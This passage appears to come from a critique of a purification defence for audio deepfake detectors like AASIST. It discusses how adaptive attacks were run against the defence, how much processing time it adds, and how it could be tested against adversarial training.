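The true error under adaptive attack could be higher still. When computing gradients, the attacker treated the whole defence as if it returned its input unchanged, as in the rounding example, and a closer approximation might make the attack stronger. The attack also ran for only 20 steps, with eight random runs of the defence at each step. At the reported speeds, those 160 runs would take between about 16 minutes and two hours per recording on AASIST, so the defence's slowness makes it harder both to attack and to test properly.

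Purification also slows detection for operators. With AASIST on a graphics processor, a clean recording takes an average of 8.2 seconds to process, and purification takes up almost all of that time. Adversarial training avoids this delay.

Kayhan and Yan compare purification with nine other defences, none of which is adversarial training. Results from separate studies cannot be used to compare the two, because the studies use different detectors, datasets and budgets. To compare them directly, researchers could adversarially train one copy of an AASIST detector, purify the input to another copy, and attack both adaptively with the same budget. They could also test a detector with both defences, since purification might remove part of a perturbation and adversarial training might help the detector resist the rest.
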